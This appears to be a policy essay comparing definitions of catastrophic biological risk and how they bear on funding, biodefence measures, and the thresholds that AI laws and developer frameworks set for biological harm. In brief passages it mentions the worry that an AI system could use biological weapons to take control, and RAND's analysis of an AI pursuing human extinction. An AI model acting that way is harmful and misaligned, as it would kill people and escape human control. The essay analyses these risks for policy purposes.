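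The argument about 1,000 deaths is strongest for an outbreak that starts small and causes obvious illness, and weaker for simultaneous attacks like those in Clade X or a disease that spreads before people feel ill. The Center's 2018 report cites modelling in which the timing of transmission could determine whether an outbreak was controllable. The hurricane comparison is also flawed, because a country that cannot cope with heavy rain will not cope with a hurricane. Routine capacity therefore seems to be needed to handle most catastrophes, but is not enough for the worst ones.

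Lewis gives three reasons why the two agendas overlap despite this. First, people with conventional priorities still care somewhat about the long run. Second, an event that could derail civilisation would also kill vast numbers of people alive today. Third, many measures work at every scale, such as a surveillance system that detects both small and large outbreaks. Lewis thinks the third reason matters most, because it lets people agree on what to do even if they disagree about the risk.

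In Lewis's experience, the disagreement is more empirical than moral. Sceptics agree the collapse of civilisation would be terrible, but they think a disease is extremely unlikely to cause it. Lewis's account seems only partly right, since the longtermist ranking also depends on counting future generations.

### Three ways to invest

Because the overlap is incomplete, Lewis distinguishes three ways to invest. A funder can support existing biosecurity work as it stands, which Lewis compares to buying an index of the whole field. A funder can also steer that work towards the worst risks, or pay for projects outside it. Lewis prefers steering, followed by outside projects, but accepts that funding the whole field could be competitive if it were much cheaper.

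Steering government biodefence spending is attractive because there is already so much of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US will spend $27 billion in 2026. Redirecting 1% of that for one year would move $270 million, which is more than the total biosecurity grants Open Philanthropy listed over the life of its programme (a little over $200 million).

Open Philanthropy has used more than one of these approaches with the Center. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a $16 million grant that included general operating support, which is close to buying the index. Open Philanthropy also paid the full cost of the Center's 2018 pathogen report, a clearer case of steering an established group towards catastrophic risks.

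### Measures that both sides support

Both sides support better disease surveillance, but they look for different signs. After interviewing more than 120 technical experts, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded in 2018 that the most likely natural source of a GCBR was an RNA virus that spreads through the air. It recommended monitoring other such viruses, including coronaviruses, the way influenza was already monitored. It also wanted selected hospitals to identify the microbes behind unexplained pneumonia, sepsis and brain infections. This would improve everyday treatment, but it works only once people become ill.

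80,000 Hours worries about a "stealth" pathogen that spreads without symptoms and causes severe harm years later. It therefore favours metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or nasal swabs without looking for a particular microbe. Sequencing might give only a few days' extra warning of an ordinary influenza pandemic, but it could provide the only warning of a stealth pathogen.

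The two sides are closer on broad-spectrum treatments, which work against many pathogens. The Center recommended research into such antivirals but admitted that success was unlikely. It also wanted narrower drugs because they were easier to find. Coefficient Giving found in an older review that broad-spectrum antivirals were getting limited attention, and it planned to fund them. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker has less reason to build a weapon if the target population is probably protected.

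Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, also suits both tests, because preventing an attack is worthwhile whether it would have killed thousands or billions. Yassif and colleagues report that the convention had an annual budget of only $1.5 million and three full-time support staff. They want more openness about laboratories, better ways to trace the source of an outbreak, and real penalties for violations. They think these measures could deter governments, because a worldwide catastrophe would usually defeat a government's own aims. For terrorist groups, some of which might want such a catastrophe, they prefer restricting access to materials and expertise.

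### Measures that depend on the test

Improving health systems in poor countries ranks much higher under the Center's definition. The Center's 2018 report discusses Yemen's record 2017 cholera outbreak, which war made far worse. The Center did not count the outbreak as a GCBR, and noted that even modest sanitation can stop cholera. But it concluded that war and other crises could raise a normally manageable microbe to GCBR level. On that view, clean water and working clinics can help prevent catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, by contrast, assumed that better health systems would do far less against extinction than against ordinary attacks.

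The ranking is reversed for refuges, which Shulman and Thornley named as an exception to their cost-benefit case. A sealed shelter with a small population would do almost nothing to control a pandemic, so it has little value under the capacity test, but it might be very valuable under the long-run test.

Protection against agents built to defeat medicine is less clear-cut. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks the best defences against engineered pandemics will come from physics and engineering, because an attacker may be able to engineer a pathogen to evade a vaccine. One option is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask that typically filters out 99% of particles, costs less than $50 and can last more than ten years in storage. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that stockpiling enough for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion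 over 20 years.

Such masks would also help against a natural respiratory pandemic, so the Center's definition supports buying some. The long-run test makes a stronger case for a stockpile large enough to keep food supplies and hospitals running if no vaccine ever works.

### Positions in between

Jaime Yassif has worked with both communities. According to an AI-generated abstract, Yassif's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017), a commentary on the Center's definition, focuses on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people and on agents that cause widespread infertility. One hundred million people is a little over 1% of humanity, near the bottom of the disputed range. In *Biosecurity, longtermism, and global catastrophic biological risks* (2021), Yassif urged biosecurity specialists to work with longtermists to prevent laboratory accidents and the misuse of biotechnology.

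In 2023, Yassif and colleagues at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) used a definition closer to the long-run test, but NTI's exercises can be less extreme. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a February 2025 exercise in which extremists used AI to help engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. That is about 0.7% of humanity, less than half the death toll of Clade X and far below Lewis's threshold.

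Recent priorities still differ in emphasis. In 2025 the Center appealed to the US government for vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, while the current 80,000 Hours profile gives most space to detection, protective equipment and limits on access to the information and materials needed to build pathogens. The profile also suggests that it may be easiest to push first for protection against natural pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 and turn later to rarer, worse threats. The 2026 US federal budget includes money for a Biothreat Radar Detection System, which the non-profit SecureBio believes could provide reliable early warning nationwide if the government sets it up well.

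## What the difference means for judging biological risk from AI

AI developers and legislators have set their own thresholds for biological harm, and most are far below both the Center's and Lewis's. The lowest are in state law. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

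Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law, which set "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators replaced this with California's term and its threshold of more than 50 people in the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

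### How developers define the harm

The large developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the protections each would require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. OpenAI expects that spreading the ability to create such new threats could cause "millions of deaths", with "few available societal safeguards", a phrase that comes close to the capacity test.

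OpenAI (2026) still describes this framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, uses the figure of 50 deaths.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two biological thresholds. One concerns people with basic technical training who want to make existing kinds of weapon, and refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a number. The other concerns novel weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This general definition resembles the long-run test, but the threshold for novel weapons starts at the scale of COVID-19, a pandemic that Lewis excludes.

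Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but gives no death toll for either, so the table below omits it.

| Threshold or event | Deaths | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50, including serious injuries | Under 0.000001% |
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | Under 0.001% |
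| OpenAI: harm from new threats at the Critical level | Millions | From about 0.01% |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | COVID-19 or worse (7 million recorded, about 15 million excess) | From about 0.1% |
| 1918 influenza, same death toll | 50–100 million | 0.6% to 1.3% |
| 1918 influenza, same share of humanity | 200–400 million | 2.5% to 5% |
| Lewis's indicator | 800 million | 10% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 100% |

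The death toll of the 1918 influenza, the Center's informal benchmark, is at least a million times the legal threshold. None of the three developers has a separate biological tier for harm far beyond past pandemics. Google DeepMind's newest tier, added in April 2026, covers harm below the severe level. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the company's two tiers as "medium-impact" weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill and "high-impact" biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people.

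A low threshold, such as more than 50 deaths, still covers the worst cases, including extinction. Developers also have a practical reason to define tiers by the user's skill and the novelty of the weapon, because they can test what a model helps people do but not how many would die. But low thresholds do not rank catastrophes by size. Under SB 53, a model that might help someone kill 60 people and one that might help someone kill 6 billion both pose a "catastrophic risk". The law lets companies use several tiers but does not require it.

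An extra tier would be useful only if it led to different protections. Anthropic's policy shows how it might. If a model could help create novel weapons, the policy recommends that the industry protect it from theft by well-resourced attackers, a higher standard than it recommends for models that could help create existing weapons. A tier for threats to civilisation could justify even stricter security, or a decision not to build the model at all.

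### What the Center asks for

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has argued for concentrating on the worst outcomes when judging AI. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), which Inglesby co-wrote, argues that evaluations should put pandemic-type risks first. The Center's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) makes a similar request to the US standards agency. It covers both large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and biological design tools (specialised models that help scientists design or analyse biological molecules).

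The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wants regulators to leave most biological models alone. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Center warned the US AI Safety Institute that the institute's proposed definition covered many models that could not enable "pandemic-scale harms" and might need no safety measures. The Center has continued to work on the subject and lists testimony on AI and biology from December 2025.

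"Pandemic-scale" harm falls far short of the end of civilisation, but the Center's focus on it is closer to the longtermist position than to that of the legislators who chose a threshold of 50 deaths. Longtermist writers want attention to the same high-consequence capabilities, and to some dangers that the Center does not single out in its requests. The Coefficient Giving team, for instance, worries that an AI system could itself use biological weapons to take control, a danger that an evaluation built around human novices would miss.

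### Forecasts and trials

The best-known forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but follow-up testing found that a model had already done so by spring 2025. The median fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

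These figures are opinions about an event with almost no precedent, and neither test depends on whether an epidemic reaches this size. One hundred thousand deaths is a five-hundredth of the lower estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic. The survey is evidence about how often a deliberate or accidental epidemic might begin to get out of control, but it provides little evidence about how bad the epidemic would become.

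Uplift trials, which measure how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm, look at an even earlier stage. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds write much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model. In one such trial, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. The groups were small, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

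*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a larger trial, this one in a laboratory, that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

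*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had predicted this kind of gap between advice and practice. It argued that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears, and that researchers should study every step an attacker must complete, including getting materials, skills and facilities, instead of testing only what a model knows. The first claim is now harder to defend, because *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, found that models already match or exceed experts on some of them. The second is better supported, since the laboratory trial found no clear uplift even though its participants had capable models.

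Developers also interpret their own results differently. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, according to its governance framework. A Google DeepMind vice president told Axios in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached its critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI is being cautious about uncertain evidence and the companies' thresholds differ.

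Only one of the major studies addresses extinction directly. In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely be an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out. People are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, so an AI system would probably need to intend extinction and keep pursuing survivors. This is evidence against an epidemic leading to extinction by accident. It is weaker evidence on the long-run test, which also covers a collapse that leaves survivors.

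No comparable study applies the Center's test. Researchers have asked whether AI helps people cause an outbreak and whether AI could end humanity, but they have much less often asked whether governments and companies could control an outbreak that AI had helped cause.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI makes epidemics that kill 100,000 people more likely, and each person killed loses 50 years of life. Each epidemic then leads to a loss of 5 million life-years. Suppose also that a small fraction of these epidemics end in human extinction instead. The 8 billion people alive today would then lose 400 billion life-years, which is 80,000 times as much. The expected loss from extinction is therefore larger than the expected loss from the other epidemics if more than about 1 in 80,000 epidemics ends in extinction. If the calculation includes 10^16 future life-years, this threshold falls to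 about 1 in 2 billion.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points adds an expected 60,000 life-years of ordinary losses a year. The table compares that with the extra losses from extinction.

| Epidemics that end in extinction | Ordinary loss | Extinction, present lives only | Extinction, future lives included |
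|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 480,000 | 12 billion |
| 1 in 80,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 billion | 60,000 | 2.4 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 60,000 | 0.5 | 12,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the first of these odds for laboratory pandemics, though their figure included permanent collapse. Thorstad thinks most conceivable events have odds like the last.

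The break-even points depend on the size of the ordinary epidemics, but not on how much AI raises the risk, as long as it raises the risk of ordinary and extinction-level epidemics in the same proportion. If the average ordinary epidemic killed 10 million people, the break-even points would be 1 in 800 for present lives and 1 in 20 million with future lives included. A few pandemics on the scale of 1918 could therefore matter more than many smaller outbreaks.

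Nobody can measure odds this small. If an outcome has never happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 in 80,000 epidemics end in extinction would therefore take about 240,000 comparable epidemics with no extinction, and showing that fewer than 1 in 2 billion do would take about 6 billion. There have been far fewer epidemics than that, and hardly any involved engineered agents. Researchers can instead build a model that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, but the chance of a mistake in the model is much greater than 1 in 2 billion.

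This is a problem for longtermists because almost no evidence could show that extinction is unlikely enough to ignore. Their conclusion then rests on the value of future lives and a guess about the probability of extinction, and better data on uplift would barely affect it. Someone who counts only present lives has a milder version of the same problem, because odds of 1 in 80,000 are also too low to measure. Leaving out future generations therefore does not show that ordinary epidemics are the larger concern.

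The Center's definition does not require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. The Center can instead ask whether hospitals, vaccine makers and governments would cope with a given outbreak, and exercises can partly test this. But the definition does not distinguish between two threats that both exceed the world's capacity to cope, even if only one could end civilisation.

### Novices and states

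The choice of test matters for policy because AI will not raise every kind of risk equally. If it mainly helps novices use known agents, there will be more attacks, but a smaller share of them will be capable of ending civilisation. If it mainly helps experts develop new agents, it may add fewer attacks, but a larger share of them may be extreme.

With a threshold of 50 deaths, novices are the obvious priority, because there are many of them and even a crude attack could kill that many people. The Center's definition gives less weight to known agents that existing vaccines or drugs can control, and more to new agents and old ones to which people have lost immunity. The long-run test shifts attention further towards skilled teams and states, which have the resources to attempt something worse than anything in nature.

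Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). But the current policy has no separate biological threshold for states. Its threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top PhD programmes, which Anthropic considers a realistic kind of group.

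Novices and states also call for different protections. An AI model that refuses dangerous requests can stop a novice, but a state may be able to steal a model or train its own. Against states, preventing theft and enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention matter more. A longtermist still has reason to care about novices, because small groups may be harder to deter than governments.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

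Anyone worried about novices will naturally focus on chatbots, which can explain and troubleshoot for people with little training. Biological design tools mostly help people who already have expertise, so they matter more under the long-run test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues for concentrating on models built for biology. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the US government test the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones.

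State law does little to regulate specialised design tools. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models trained on a broad range of data, designed for general use and built with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would normally exclude a specialised tool however dangerous it was. The laws set a very low threshold for harm but leave out some of the tools most relevant to extreme harm.

Regulating those tools can hinder scientists who use them for legitimate research. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that governments need to understand what biological models can do before regulating them. Anita Cicero of the Center and several co-authors wanted rules for advanced models that pose "potential high-consequence threats", whoever funds them. The disagreement has become less clear-cut because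 general-purpose models can now do specialist work themselves. Testing chatbots and design tools separately could therefore miss what they can do together.

### Counting the benefits

AI could also help people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, and these benefits count directly under the capacity test. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that public health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread. Axios reports that Google is giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity groups wider access to its models. This is one way to gain such benefits without offering the same capabilities to everyone.

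In the example above, the ordinary risk that AI adds amounts to 60,000 life-years lost a year, the equivalent of 1,200 deaths. Medical advances that saved just over 1,200 lives a year would outweigh it. If 1 in 10,000 of the epidemics ended in extinction and future lives counted, the advances would have to save about 240 million lives a year, which is impossible.

That comparison is biased against AI if it counts how the risks affect the future but not how the benefits do. A detection system or a broad-spectrum drug that slightly reduced the chance of extinction would also save billions of expected life-years. A longtermist should therefore favour AI research that protects against unfamiliar agents over research that only improves seasonal vaccines, and should accept stricter limits on models that could help design such agents. Someone applying the Center's definition would give more weight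 to the seasonal work, because the factories and trial networks it supports are part of the capacity to respond to a pandemic.
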